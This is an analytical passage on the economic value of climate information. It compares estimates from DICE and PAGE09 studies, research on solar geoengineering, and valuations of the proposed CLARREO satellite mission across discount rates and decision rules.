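Kousky and Cooke (2012), in *The Value of Information in a Risk Management Approach to Climate Change*, show on a small scale what such an extension involves. They took equations based on DICE and replaced three fixed numbers with probability distributions: climate sensitivity, the exponent in the damage function, and the number that determines how much output depends on capital. They let the damage exponent, which is 2 in DICE, take any value from 1 to 3, so 3°C of warming could do anywhere from about 3 to 27 times as much harm as 1°C.

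Mori and Shiogama represent the date when uncertainty is resolved in such a model by requiring the planner to make the same choices in every possible state of the world until then. Moving that date one year closer lifts the constraint a year sooner, and Nordhaus and Popp estimate the gain from this kind of change at $1 billion to $2 billion. They used five approaches to estimate the value of information, both for all the uncertain parameters together and for individual ones.

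### Comparing the estimate with research spending

The estimate is the value of getting the answers one year sooner, not the amount worth spending on research each year. If a programme cost $1 billion a year for ten years and brought the answers forward by only three years, it would return $3 billion to $6 billion for the $10 billion spent.

Yohe's results are similar in size. His average of $34 billion for learning about damages 25 years early is about $1.4 billion a year. Neither figure should be multiplied over much longer periods, because Peck and Teisberg found that the value rises sharply with the length of the delay avoided.

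Dinan and Shackleton (2005), in *Uncertainty in Analyzing Climate Change*, a paper for the Congressional Budget Office, criticise Nordhaus and Popp for measuring only the benefits of research, not its cost. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme estimated in 2010 that the world spent $4 billion to $6 billion a year on climate observations (cited in Hwang, Tol and Hofkes, *Active Learning and Optimal Climate Policy*). On Nordhaus and Popp's values, a year of such spending would pay for itself if it brought the answers forward by two to six years. The comparison is loose, since the spending figure is 13 years newer than Nordhaus and Popp's estimate and climate observations have other uses.

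### Why the cost of cutting emissions ranks so high

The cost of cutting emissions depends on technology, fuel markets and how people respond to prices, not on the climate. It matters here because information about this cost, like information about the climate, has value if it would change the chosen policy.

New information about the climate may not change the best decision. In an example from Kousky and Cooke, a planner's probability that climate sensitivity is low falls from 66% to 30% after a study. Moderate emission cuts are still her best option, so this result is worth nothing to her.

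New information about costs can change the best policy directly. In an example from Dinan and Shackleton, each tonne of carbon a country avoids emitting is worth $10. At the expected cost, the country should cut 29 million tonnes. If cutting turns out to cost half as much as expected, it should cut 56 million tonnes, and if it costs 50% more, it should cut 19 million.

In a simplified version of this example, the cost of cutting one more tonne is expected to rise in a straight line from zero to $10 at 29 million tonnes, but actual costs are equally likely to be half or one and a half times as high. The benefit per tonne is equally likely to be $5 or $15. A government that knows neither the actual costs nor the benefit, and must fix the size of the cut in advance, does best to choose 29 million tonnes, for an expected net benefit of $145 million. The table shows how much it would gain, in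 millions of dollars, by learning more before it decides.

| What the government learns | Gain if it fixes the size of the cut | Gain if it sets a tax |
|---|---|---|
| Cost only | 48.3 | 0 |
| Benefit only | 36.3 | 48.3 |
| Both | 96.7 | 48.3 |

Knowing the cost of cutting emissions is worth more than knowing the benefit if the government fixes the size of the cut, but it is worth nothing if the government sets a tax. Under a tax, companies cut emissions until the next tonne would cost more than the tax, so they respond to the true cost even if the government does not know it. Dinan and Shackleton use this point to argue for taxes over fixed limits. A tax does not help in the same way with unknown damages, since companies have no reason to respond to them.

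A high value for cost information therefore applies best to governments that fix quantities, and such a government could gain part of that value without any research by switching to a tax. The zero in the table is correct only if each tonne does the same harm however many tonnes the country cuts. That is a reasonable assumption for one year's emissions, because the gas accumulates over centuries, but it is less reasonable for a century of policy.

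Discounting also makes knowing the cost of emission cuts more valuable relative to knowing the damage from climate change, because the world pays for the cuts soon, while most of the damage they prevent is a century or more away.

### Why the separate values do not add up

Knowing the cost makes it more useful to learn the benefit, and vice versa. In the first column of the table, learning both is worth $96.7 million, while the values of learning each alone add up to $84.6 million. If cutting is cheap and the benefit is high, the best cut is 87 million tonnes. A government that learned only that cutting was cheap would cut 58 million, and one that learned only that the benefit was high would cut 43.5 million.

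The values of learning single parameters can add up to more or less than the value of learning them all. In the coffee example they added up to more, because learning the solvent's potency was often enough to settle the decision, and the other facts then added little. So although Nordhaus and Popp attribute 75% of the value to damages and abatement costs, research on everything else, done alone, would not necessarily be worth the remaining 25%.

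The ranking also reflects only how valuable it would be to know each quantity, not how easy it would be to learn. Dinan and Shackleton describe a survey in which Nordhaus asked experts for their best guess of the loss from 3°C of warming by 2095. The answers ranged from 0.3% to 21% of world output, and natural scientists tended to expect larger losses than social scientists. Much of the disagreement concerned harm to things without a market price, such as species and ecosystems. Research can show how many species a warmer world would lose, but it cannot settle how much people should be willing to pay to keep them. If part of the uncertainty about damages comes from disagreement about what matters, research can deliver only part of the benefit that Nordhaus and Popp attribute to learning what the damages are.

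### Catastrophes and thin tails

Critics often object that climate-economy models of this period give too little weight to catastrophes. *What is the economic value of information about climate thresholds?* reports that early studies projected a fairly smooth response to emissions. *Incorporating catastrophic climate change into policy analysis* (2014) cites the economist Robert Pindyck, who argued that any economic case for stringent emissions cuts must rest on the possibility of a catastrophe. If a prior has a thin tail, meaning that probability falls very quickly as outcomes become more extreme, research that might warn of a catastrophe will seem to have little value.

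A model can also include catastrophes but leave out the value of learning about them. In later work, Nordhaus converted experts' estimates of the chance of losing a quarter of world output into a guaranteed loss of 0.36% of output for 2.5°C of warming. A risk-neutral planner faces the same average loss either way. But the conversion removes the difference between a world that suffers the catastrophe and one that does not, and that difference makes it worth finding out which world we are in.

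Hwang and colleagues tested a prior with a fat tail. In their model, climate sensitivity is 1.2°C divided by 1 − f, where f measures how strongly effects such as extra water vapour amplify the initial warming. They gave f a normal distribution with a mean of 0.65, which corresponds to a sensitivity of 3.4°C, and a standard deviation of 0.13. Sensitivity is 2.0°C at two standard deviations below the mean and 13.3°C at two standard deviations above it. The best policy in this model was to spend far more on measuring global temperature than the world does now, and learning mattered more when the risk was greater.

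This result supports the objection for climate sensitivity but has little bearing on damages, which ranked higher in Nordhaus and Popp's study. Because most empirical studies of damages stopped at 3°C, *The value of information for integrated assessment models of climate change* (Newbold and Marten, 2014) treated damages at high temperatures as a separate unknown with its own value of information. A fatter tail will not necessarily raise every such value, since Hammitt and Shlyakhter showed that more uncertainty can make information less valuable.

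### A planner who optimises for the whole world

Calculations of this kind assume a single planner who weighs costs against damages for the whole world and chooses the best policy. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) objects that this presumes the planner knows enough about the climate and the economy to optimise.

Kousky and Cooke propose that the planner instead limit the risk of disaster, as regulators do for banks and insurers. In their example, she must keep warming below 3°C with a probability of at least 95%. Only the two strictest of five policies qualify, and the better of them yields an expected output of 233 in the model's units. If a study then lowers her average estimate of climate sensitivity from 2.08 to 1.2°C, the third policy also qualifies and yields 270, a gain of 37. A planner who maximised expected output would choose the laxest policy before and after the study,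 so the same result would have no value to her. Kousky and Cooke chose their inputs for illustration and report only this favourable result, so the gain of 37 is not the study's expected value. But the example shows that the value of climate information can depend on the planner's aim.

The value of information can even be negative under some policy goals. *Cost-Risk Analysis Reconsidered* (Khabbazan, 2022), which uses a model also called PRICE, discusses this problem for temperature targets. Suppose a planner must meet a target with a probability of two-thirds. While she is uncertain, she can accept missing it in the worst third of cases. If she learns that she is in one of those cases, the rule requires much deeper emissions cuts, or cuts that are no longer possible.

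*Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022) does not weight rival climate models by probability. A policy's regret in a given case is the gap between its result and the best possible result in that case, and the planner chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. This method requires no prior, but without one the planner cannot calculate an expected value of information.

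Assuming an optimising planner could make the estimate too low, because it leaves out the large gains that Peck and Teisberg found when early knowledge ends a bad policy, or too high, because governments might learn the truth and do nothing.

### The discount rate

Dinan and Shackleton report one application of DICE in which the present value of the damage from a tonne of carbon was about $8 at a discount rate of 4% and nearly $29 at 2%. The cost of a mistake in the tax grows roughly with the square of its size, so if mistakes grew in proportion to the damage, the lower rate would make them about 13 times as costly. Information that prevented them would be worth correspondingly more. A lower rate would also favour research on damages over research on abatement costs.

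Many economists reply that the discount rate should follow the market return on long-term investments, since society gives up that return when it spends on emission cuts. Future returns are uncertain, and Dinan and Shackleton cite a study in which allowing for this raised the present value of climate damage by 7% to 95%. Lowering the rate from 4% to 2% has a much larger effect. Kousky and Cooke regard the choice of rate as a disagreement about values that better information cannot resolve. An estimate like Nordhaus and Popp's is therefore easier to interpret if it comes with results for several rates.

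### Knowledge that arrives gradually

Hwang and colleagues classify Nordhaus and Popp's study as one in which information arrives at set times, regardless of what the planner does. In practice, knowledge accumulates slowly and costs money to acquire.

Mori and Shiogama did not assume that the uncertainty would be resolved all at once. They estimated how quickly temperature records will narrow the forecasts. If today's network of surface measurements stays in place, more than 60% of the uncertainty about temperatures in the 2090s should be gone by 2039, and about 80% by 2089. They found that this partial knowledge was still valuable, and much more so under a stricter climate target. Because most of the narrowing comes early, speeding up the first few decades of learning may matter more than reaching the final answer sooner.

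Their test covers only learning from temperature observations. Hwang and colleagues describe another way to learn, called experimentation, in which a planner accepts a somewhat worse policy now because its results will be informative. This could apply to abatement costs. A government can learn about these costs by introducing a carbon tax and observing how far emissions fall, so waiting to learn the costs before acting delays some of the evidence.

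## Later estimates in the trillions

More recent studies value climate information in the trillions of dollars, whereas Nordhaus and Popp found $1 billion to $2 billion a year. In *The $10 trillion value of better information about the transient climate response* (2015), Chris Hope of the University of Cambridge estimated the value of knowing one feature of the climate more precisely. Harding, Belaia and Keith (2022), in *The value of information about solar geoengineering*, estimated a similar value for learning how well a technology for cooling the planet would work. Part of the gap disappears once the figures measure the same thing. Much of the rest probably comes from assumptions that make mistakes in climate policy more expensive, but it is hard to say how much each assumption contributes.

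### Hope's $10 trillion

The *transient climate response* is the rise in average global temperature after carbon dioxide in the air has grown by 1% a year for 70 years, about long enough for it to double. It is smaller than climate sensitivity because the oceans are still warming at that point, and it is a better guide to the warming people will experience this century. Cambridge Judge Business School's *The value of climate change research* (2015) gives the traditional range for the transient response as 1 to 2.8°C, and quotes Hope's view that no other physical quantity contributes more to uncertainty about the impacts of climate change.

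Hope used his own integrated assessment model, PAGE09, which covers eight regions up to 2200 (Hope, 2011, *The PAGE09 Integrated Assessment Model*). It adds up economic losses, losses without a market price, damage from rising seas, and the cost of abrupt changes such as the melting of the Greenland ice sheet. The user enters uncertain quantities as probability distributions, and the model draws values from them many thousands of times.

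For the transient response, the standard distribution is a triangle that starts at 1°C, peaks at 1.3°C and ends at 2.8°C. Hope (2012), in *Results from the PAGE09 model*, shows how the model combines the transient response, T, with the time the Earth takes to respond, τ, to obtain climate sensitivity:

climate sensitivity = T / [1 − (τ/70)(1 − e^(−70/τ))]

The average inputs, 1.7°C and 35 years, give a sensitivity of 3.0°C, while the highest, 2.8°C and 65 years, give 7.2°C. The distribution therefore has a long tail of severe outcomes, even though both inputs have fixed upper limits.

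Hope also raised the average climate sensitivity from 3 to 4°C in two ways. When he did this by raising the transient response, average warming in 2100 increased from 3.9 to 5.3°C, and the present value of all damages and costs was $821 trillion. When he did it by making the Earth respond more slowly, warming increased only to 4.4°C, and the present value was $591 trillion. A planner would therefore need to know how quickly the Earth responds as well as the climate sensitivity.

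Hope looks for the best policy under uncertainty by searching for the emissions path with the lowest average total of climate damage and abatement costs. *Optimal carbon emissions and the social cost of carbon over time* (Hope 2008) did this with an older version of the model, PAGE2002. On the best path, emissions were 34% above their 2000 level in 2020 and 88% below it in 2100.

The value of better information is the amount the planner expects to save by repeating this search with a narrower range of transient responses. The new range may turn out to be towards the high or the low end of the old one. Hope found that roughly halving the range would be worth $10.3 trillion in 2005 dollars if governments could adjust emissions in 2020, and $9.7 trillion if they could do so by 2030.

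Halving the spread of a distribution removes three-quarters of its variance. If losses grow with the square of the error, research that halves the spread would be worth about three-quarters as much as perfect information, so knowing the transient response exactly would be worth about $14 trillion. This is only a rule of thumb, but it makes Hope's figure easier to compare with others.

Hope's estimate is the same however the range is halved. In *Real Option Value for New Measurements of Cloud Radiative Forcing*, Cooke, Golub and colleagues (2016) note that Hope suggests running high-resolution climate models on supercomputers but does not analyse how the learning would happen. In their own work on satellites, the date and amount of learning depend on the instruments, the length of the record and the true value of the quantity being measured, so they object to fixing either in advance. Hope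 accepts that governments would gain the $10 trillion only if they changed emissions in response to the new information.

### Damages at high temperatures

Hope estimated the value of knowledge about the physical climate. Newbold and Marten compared three unknowns: climate sensitivity, the damage from additional warming when temperatures are low, and the damage from additional warming when they are high. In their model, a planner can commission a new study before setting a carbon tax. The value of the study is the largest fixed share of consumption she would give up for it.

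Newbold and Marten calculated this value for studies of varying precision. In their central results, information about damages at high temperatures was worth the most. This fits Yohe's finding that damages matter more than sensitivity.

For a planner who decides optimally, a more precise study of a quantity is always worth at least as much as a less precise one. But the order of priority can change if some quantities are harder to study than others, which is why the solvent's potency fell from first place to last in the coffee example. Damages at high temperatures may also be hard to study, since nobody has observed an economy in a world 5°C warmer. Hope (2015), in *Modelling the Risks of Climate Change*, nevertheless urged a committee of the American National Academies to commission studies of a world 8°C warmer. Newbold and Marten's result supports that priority if we can learn enough from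 such studies.

### Learning whether solar geoengineering works

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, usually with sulphur particles released high in the atmosphere. It would be cheap compared with cutting emissions, but it can't exactly reverse the effects of greenhouse gases. It might restore the average temperature while making droughts or floods worse in some regions.

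Harding and colleagues added this option and carbon dioxide removal to a version of DICE. They represented the regional effects of greenhouse gases and of geoengineering as two arrows, and measured efficacy by the angle between them. At 0°, geoengineering can undo the change in every region. At larger angles, it corrects some regional changes and worsens others. The model allows five possible angles, from 2°, where geoengineering could remove 99% of climate damage, to 47°, where it could remove 45%.

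They then compared a planner who learns the angle in a given year with one who never learns it. With a discount rate of 3%, perfect information was worth about $9.3 trillion if it arrived in 2020 and about $5 trillion if it arrived in 2120. A study that reduced the uncertainty by a third in 2030 was worth about $4.5 trillion, roughly half the value of perfect information. The rule of thumb about variance gives nearly the same share, because cutting the spread by a third removes five-ninths of the variance.

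Most of this value comes from lower climate damage, and a smaller part from savings on emission cuts. In the model, good news about geoengineering leads the planner to cut emissions less, but she gains more from choosing the right amount of cooling than from those savings. This contrasts with a common fear among critics of geoengineering research that good news would mainly serve as an excuse to cut less.

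Harding and colleagues also calculated that knowing climate sensitivity exactly in 2020 would be worth about $18 trillion without geoengineering and about $6 trillion with it. An unexpectedly sensitive climate does less harm if a planner can cool the planet quickly, so advance warning is worth less to her. The $9.3 trillion for geoengineering lies between these two figures. Hope's model has no geoengineering, so the $14 trillion implied by his result is best compared with the $18 trillion, which is fairly close.

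Harding and colleagues estimate that a large research programme would cost about $2 billion and conclude that its benefits would be about a thousand times greater, even if it removed only a fifth of the uncertainty. They say that their values could be wrong by a factor of three or more. The assumption that $2 billion of research could remove a fifth of the uncertainty is more doubtful than these values. In *Uncertain Remedies to Fight Uncertain Consequences*, Meier and Traeger (2023) think it unlikely that anyone can greatly reduce the uncertainty about cooling and side effects without large-scale tests of geoengineering.

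### The cost of overconfidence

Harding and colleagues also considered a planner who is wrong about geoengineering and never finds out. If she believes it works perfectly when the true angle is 45°, the mistake costs about $115 trillion, because she cuts emissions too little and suffers more damage. The opposite mistake, believing the angle is 45° when geoengineering works perfectly, costs about $95 trillion.

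These are extreme cases. In a second calculation, the planner learns the truth in 2050 and the true angle is drawn from the model's prior. Complete confidence that geoengineering works perfectly then costs up to $1.9 trillion on average, and a worldwide ban until 2050 costs about $10 trillion. The cost of overconfidence seems low here partly because the overconfidence ends in 2050, and partly because the prior gives a low probability to geoengineering working badly. A prior that gave this a higher probability would raise the cost of overconfidence and lower the cost of a ban.

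Both calculations assume a single planner acting for the whole world. But one country could deploy geoengineering alone, and Harding and colleagues acknowledge that better information might make this more likely and lead to conflict. In that case, information that would help a single planner could leave the world worse off.

### Learning by trying

Harding and colleagues treat the information as coming from outside the model. Meier and Traeger (2026), in a revised version of *Uncertain Remedies to Fight Uncertain Consequences*, study how the case for geoengineering changes when the planner expects to learn. In the 2023 version, the planner learns by using the technology, which she can start doing in 2050, when the world has warmed by 1.8°C. After a decade of use, she knows much more about how much it cools the planet and what harm it does, although some long-term uncertainty remains.

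Before the planner learns, the expected net benefit is 0.19% of world output, and afterwards it is 0.28%. Some of that increase comes from higher temperatures and carbon dioxide levels, which make cooling more useful. To separate this effect from that of learning, Meier and Traeger forced the planner to ignore what she had learned, and the benefit was 0.21%. Learning therefore accounts for about 0.07% of output. If world output were $100 trillion, that would be $70 billion a year.

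The gain arises because the planner can adjust. She may use twice as much sulphur as at first if the side effects prove mild, or stop if they prove severe. The chance that she stops is 25%, partly because Meier and Traeger assume that governments will continue only if the benefit exceeds 0.1% of output. If climate damages are about twice as high, that chance falls to just under 10%.

The prospect of learning slightly reduces the initial amount of sulphur but makes geoengineering more attractive overall, because the planner can change course. The option of geoengineering also weakens the case for cutting emissions in the meantime. In the model without uncertainty, it lowers the best carbon price from $53 to $38 a tonne of carbon dioxide, and long-term uncertainty raises that only to $40. If geoengineering then fails, the price returns to $53, but the world will have cut emissions too little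 while hoping it would work. Meier and Traeger see this as a reason to do the research and testing soon, though opponents can also use it to argue against relying on geoengineering at all.

With moderate climate damages, learning about side effects was worth more than learning about cooling. Harding and colleagues treated the direct side effects as known, because varying them changed the best policy in their model relatively little. Their $9.3 trillion estimate therefore excludes the value of learning about those effects, which may be substantial.

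### Why the totals are so much larger

The studies differ in what the planner learns and in what would happen if she did not learn it.

| Study | What the planner learns | Alternative | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yohe | Whether climate sensitivity is high | She learns it 25 years later | $0.7 billion to $2 billion |
| Nordhaus and Popp | All the uncertain quantities | She learns them one year later | $1 billion to $2 billion |
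| Hope | The transient response, with half the uncertainty, by 2020 | The uncertainty remains | $10.3 trillion |
| Harding and colleagues | Climate sensitivity exactly, in 2020, without geoengineering | She never learns it | $18 trillion |

Nordhaus and Popp report the value of learning one year earlier, while Hope reports a total. His total is thousands of times their value, but his two figures imply that each year of delay costs about $60 billion, which is 30 to 60 times their value. This difference in definitions explains less of the gap between Hope and Yohe. At $60 billion a year, learning 25 years earlier would be worth $1.5 trillion, still more than a thousand times Yohe's average for climate sensitivity.

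Higher carbon prices alone could explain the remaining gap. Yohe's best tax for 2010 was $4.18 a tonne of carbon, or about $1.10 a tonne of carbon dioxide. In PAGE09, the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2010 averages $106, which is about 65 times as high after adjusting for inflation. If mistakes in the tax grew in the same proportion, and their cost grew with the square of their size, information would be worth about 4,000 times as much. The true factor is probably lower, because emission cuts become more expensive as they get deeper.

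This comparison is an inference, and it does not show why the price rose. PAGE2002's damage estimate was $14 a tonne of carbon, or just under $4 a tonne of carbon dioxide, so the estimate also rose more than 25-fold between two versions of Hope's model. Estimates from other models increased too, as the title of *Estimates of the social cost of carbon have increased over time* (2021) indicates. The price depends on several assumptions.

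**Damages.** Yohe's basic damage function gives a loss of 6.4% of output at 6°C. In Hope's illustration of the PAGE09 function, losses would reach all of output at about 6°C if the model did not flatten the curve. PAGE09 also gives extra weight to losses in poor regions. With its average settings, a dollar lost in a region with a tenth of the European Union's income counts as nearly $15, so Hope's trillions are not simply money the world would save. Higher damages can make learning more valuable within a single model. When Meier and Traeger doubled climate damages, the rise in net benefit after learning went from 0.09% to 0.14% of output. How much of the gap between Hope's and Yohe's estimates comes from damages can only be inferred.

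The discount rate has a large effect on these estimates. Cooke and colleagues report that an improved satellite system was worth $16.7 trillion at a discount rate of 2.5%, $9 trillion at 3% and $1.07 trillion at 5%. In Yohe's study, a dollar of damage in 2100 counted for about a cent. At the 3% rate used by Harding and colleagues, it counts for about nine cents. In proportional terms, about half of this increase comes from the lower rate, and the rest comes from measuring the value in 2020 instead of 1995.

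A long tail can raise average damages considerably. Hope estimates that thawing permafrost would add a median of $18 trillion in damage, but an average of $43 trillion. It is less clear that tails explain the higher value of information about the climate's sensitivity, since Yohe already gave a 5% probability to a sensitivity of 4.8°C. PAGE09's distribution has about three times the variance of Yohe's. Under the square rule, this would make information about three times as valuable, which would account for only a small part of the thousandfold gap.

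New options for action can raise or lower the value of information. In Harding and colleagues' model, geoengineering cut the value of knowing climate sensitivity by two-thirds, but it also created a new question that was valuable to answer. Yohe found higher values when fossil fuels were easier to replace. None of these studies shows that a wider choice of actions explains the larger totals, and Hope's estimate reaches the trillions without geoengineering.

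## Valuing a measuring instrument: climate satellites

Hope's estimate assumes that researchers will halve an uncertainty by a certain year. In *Value of Information for Climate Observing Systems* (2013), Roger Cooke of the research institute Resources for the Future, Bruce Wielicki of NASA, and their colleagues instead calculated when a particular instrument would deliver an answer. The instrument was CLARREO (Climate Absolute Radiance and Refractivity Observatory), a proposed satellite mission accurate enough to establish a warming trend years sooner than existing satellites. The paper values the mission at between $2 trillion and $30 trillion, assuming that governments will cut emissions as soon as the satellites confirm that warming has passed a set threshold.

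### From accuracy to years

Existing satellites are poorly suited to measuring slow trends because their calibration drifts over years in orbit, and a replacement may give slightly different readings from its predecessor. CLARREO would serve as a reference, passing beneath other satellites and measuring the same scenes so that scientists could correct the other instruments. In *What is the Correct Level of National Investment in Climate Science?*, Wielicki, Cooke and colleagues expected it to be 5 to 10 times as accurate as the instruments then in orbit.

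Even a perfect instrument would need a long record, because the climate also varies naturally from year to year. The variance of a trend measured over t years is

(12 / t³) × (natural variability + calibration error + orbital sampling error)

Each term in the second bracket is the variance from one source multiplied by the time over which its errors persist. Sampling error arises because a satellite observes only part of the Earth at any moment. Since the record length is cubed, doubling it reduces the standard deviation of the trend by a factor of about 2.8.

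Cooke and colleagues give figures for the sunlight that clouds reflect. Natural variability contributes 0.29 to the bracket for any instrument. For existing satellites, calibration error adds 10 and sampling error adds almost nothing, which brings the total to about 10.3. For CLARREO, calibration error adds only 0.23 and sampling error 0.04, for a total of about 0.56. The time needed to reach a given precision grows with the cube root of the total, so existing satellites need about 2.6 times as long as CLARREO. They would take 53 years to match what CLARREO could establish in 20. A perfect instrument would take 16 years, so improving on CLARREO's accuracy would save little time.

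### The trigger

The studies assume that the world follows a business-as-usual path until scientists are 95% confident that the planet is warming by more than 0.2°C per decade, and then switches to a path with lower emissions. The capability thresholds in AI companies' safety policies work similarly, since a test result above the threshold calls for stronger safeguards.

The more sensitive the climate is, the sooner scientists can be 95% confident that it is warming by more than 0.2°C per decade. That confidence requires the measured trend to exceed 0.2°C by 1.65 standard deviations. If the measured trend is 0.3°C per decade, the standard deviation has to fall to about 0.06°C. If it is 0.4°C, 0.12°C is enough, and the satellites reach that precision in 37% less time.

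In *Using the social cost of carbon to value earth observing systems*, Cooke, Golub and colleagues (2016) used DICE to calculate how fast the planet would warm at each climate sensitivity. With a sensitivity of 3°C and no change in policy, the rate reaches 0.25°C per decade between 2015 and 2025, so any delay after that comes from waiting for confidence. If the records start in 2020, CLARREO triggers the switch in 2040 when climate sensitivity is between about 3.4 and 4.7°C. Existing satellites trigger it by 2040 only when sensitivity is above 8.5°C, and CLARREO would then trigger it in 2035. Below about 2°C, neither system triggers a switch within the period studied. Wielicki and colleagues estimate that CLARREO's lead is typically 15 to 20 years.

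The 2020 start also assumes that scientists could by then greatly reduce the uncertainty about aerosols, small airborne particles that mostly cool the planet. Otherwise, they could learn much less about climate sensitivity from the observed warming, however accurate the satellites were.

### Damages avoided

The 2013 study drew many values of climate sensitivity from a probability distribution. For each value, it found the two switching dates, calculated the climate damage that would follow each, and discounted the difference to the present. The value of CLARREO is the average of these discounted differences. The table gives the results in trillions of 2008 dollars for a switch to DICE's optimal emissions path.

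| Present value of climate damage | 2.5% discount rate | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world never switches | 345.4 | 209.1 | 43.0 |
| It switches when existing satellites confirm the trend | 90.7 | 65.2 | 23.3 |
| It switches when CLARREO confirms the trend | 73.1 | 53.6 | 20.1 |
| Value of CLARREO | 17.6 | 11.7 | 3.1 |

At a discount rate of 3%, a policy change based on existing satellites avoids $144 trillion of damage, and CLARREO adds $12 trillion. Most of the benefit comes from the policy change, which the existing satellites would eventually trigger without CLARREO.

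The value falls steeply as the discount rate rises, because most of the avoided damage lies far in the future.

Cooke and colleagues also varied the other assumptions. These are the results at a discount rate of 3%:

| Change from the base case | Value of CLARREO (trillions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7 |
| Governments require 97.5% confidence | 14.2 |
| The threshold is 0.3°C per decade | 14.4 |
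| Governments switch to a much stricter emissions path | 15.6 |
| All three of these changes | 20.3 |
| The launch is in 2030 instead of 2020 | 9.2 |

The strict path comes from the Stern Review, a British government report on climate economics that argued for deep early cuts.

CLARREO is worth more when governments demand stronger evidence before acting. A stricter rule delays the switch under both systems, but the delay is longer with existing satellites, so CLARREO saves more time. The world is still worse off under the stricter rule, because it suffers more damage while it waits. A high value for the instrument may therefore partly reflect a bad decision rule.

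No government would change its policy because of one satellite, so Wielicki and colleagues attribute the value to a complete climate observing system of which CLARREO would be a key part. Such a system would cost about $10 billion a year extra, or $200 billion to $250 billion in present value over 30 years, according to slides for a 2019 webinar at the RFF-CMCC European Institute on Economics and the Environment. The claim that every dollar invested would return about $50 is based on this estimate. The ten-year delay in the table costs about $250 billion per year, roughly the extra cost of the whole system over 30 years.

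### Counting the cost of emission cuts

The 2013 study counted the damage that an earlier switch would avoid but left out the cost of cutting emissions, so switching earlier or to a stricter path always looked better. The 2016 study subtracted that cost. The table compares the results, again in trillions of 2008 dollars.

| What the study counts | Path after the switch | 2.5% discount rate | 3% | 5% |
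|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damages avoided | DICE optimal | 17.6 | 11.7 | 3.1 |
| Damages avoided | Stern | 22.3 | 15.6 | 5.0 |
| Net benefits | DICE optimal | 9.9 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| Net benefits | Limit warming to 2.5°C | 15.4 | 8.3 | 0.5 |
| Net benefits | Stern | 14.7 | 6.5 | −1.2 |
| Net benefits | Chosen after the trigger | 16.7 | 9.0 | 1.1 |

For the DICE path, the value falls by about half at 3% and by more than two-thirds at 5%. The Stern path is no longer the best choice at any of the three rates.

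At a 5% discount rate, CLARREO has a negative value if it triggers a switch to the Stern path. That path's costs come early and its benefits come late, so at this rate the switch does more harm than good, and CLARREO only makes the switch happen sooner. Free information can't have a negative value for someone who decides optimally, but here the rule requires governments to act on it even when acting makes things worse.

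The cost of emission cuts probably does not explain the whole fall in value. In the 2013 study, a switch triggered by CLARREO avoided $156 trillion of damage at a 3% rate. In the 2016 study, the same switch had a net benefit of $32 trillion. If the avoided damage were the same in both, cutting emissions would have to cost $124 trillion, but the 2016 study puts the cost of the DICE path at about $20 trillion. The calculation of damages seems to have changed as well.

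The annual damage figures in the 2016 study are also puzzling. They show no damage on the Stern path from 2095 onwards, although the world is still 1.7°C warmer than before industrialisation. On the DICE path, damage falls from $3.1 trillion in 2085 to $0.6 trillion in 2115 while warming rises from 2.5 to 2.7°C. Damage in DICE depends on temperature, so these figures look far too low. If the valuation used them, it overstated the benefit of switching, and probably the value of switching early.

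### Choosing the path after the trigger

In the last row of the table, the satellites are a *real option*, which in economics is the right to decide later, when more is known. Governments still wait for the trigger, but then choose whichever of the three paths looks best.

The date of the trigger helps governments choose a path. If CLARREO triggers the switch in 2040, climate sensitivity is probably between 3.4 and 4.7°C. An earlier trigger suggests a higher sensitivity and favours the Stern path, while a late one favours the milder DICE path. To calculate what this choice is worth, Cooke and colleagues drew 924 values of climate sensitivity and grouped them by the year CLARREO would trigger the switch. They then picked one path for each group, since governments could not tell the cases within a group apart.

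Being free to choose the path adds only about 8% to the value of the best fixed path. At discount rates of 2.5% and 3%, the Stern path is clearly the best choice only when climate sensitivity is above 6°C, which has a probability of about 10%. A wider choice of paths would probably add more. However, the option value could be slightly too high, because the method picks the path on which CLARREO has the largest advantage over existing satellites, which is not always the path with the highest net benefit. At a 2.5% discount rate, for example, the Stern path has the higher average net benefit, but CLARREO's advantage is larger on the 2.5°C path.

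Cooke and colleagues then repeated the calculation using the trend in sunlight reflected by clouds instead of the trend in temperature. The cloud trend is more directly informative about climate sensitivity because the largest source of uncertainty about sensitivity is how clouds respond to warming. The trigger was 95% confidence that the change in reflected sunlight, on the study's scale, was above −0.1% per decade. CLARREO was worth $38.8 trillion at a discount rate of 2.5%, $19.9 trillion at 3% and $2.0 trillion at 5%, about twice as much as in the temperature version.

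The value is higher because existing satellites take so long to detect a trend in clouds. Where CLARREO would trigger a switch in 2040, existing satellites would trigger one only between 2070 and 2080. All of the value comes from the 43% of cases in which climate sensitivity is above 3.2°C, because neither system triggers a switch at lower sensitivities.

Part of the difference between clouds and temperature comes from an assumption about how often agencies replace their instruments. *Monetizing the Value of Measurements of Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity* (2020), a later paper from the same project, explains that the cloud instruments were assumed to last ten years and the temperature instruments five. Calibration errors therefore persist longer in the cloud record. If both lasted five years, existing satellites would take about 42 years instead of 53 in the earlier example, and CLARREO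 about 19 instead of 20, reducing CLARREO's lead from 33 years to about 24.

### When governments do not switch on time

All of these values assume that governments act as soon as the evidence passes the threshold and that emissions then fall immediately to the new path. In 2045, switching from business as usual to the DICE path would cut carbon emissions from 16.7 to 11.2 billion tonnes a year, and switching to the Stern path would cut them to 4.2 billion. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge this "cliff" but leave it outside the scope of their study.

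A rough calculation shows how much the response matters. It assumes that CLARREO leads existing satellites by 17.5 years, the middle of the range that Wielicki and colleagues give, and that each year of the lead is equally valuable. The table starts from the real-option value at a 3% discount rate.

| How governments respond | Value of CLARREO (trillions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| They switch at once, whichever system confirms the trend | 9.0 |
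| They switch ten years late, whichever system confirms it | About 7 |
| They switch five years late if only CLARREO has confirmed it | 6.4 |
| They switch ten years late if only CLARREO has confirmed it | 3.9 |
| They have a 10% chance of switching, whichever system confirms it | 0.9 |
| They have a 10% chance of switching, and are ten years late if only CLARREO has confirmed it | 0.4 |
| They wait until existing satellites confirm it | 0 |

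A general delay does limited harm because it postpones both switches without shortening CLARREO's lead. The figure of 7 is based on the assumption that such a delay has about the same effect as launching ten years late, which reduced the value in the 2013 study by about a fifth. Distrust of the new instrument does much more harm, because governments that wait for older satellites to confirm what CLARREO has found lose some or all of the years it could have saved.

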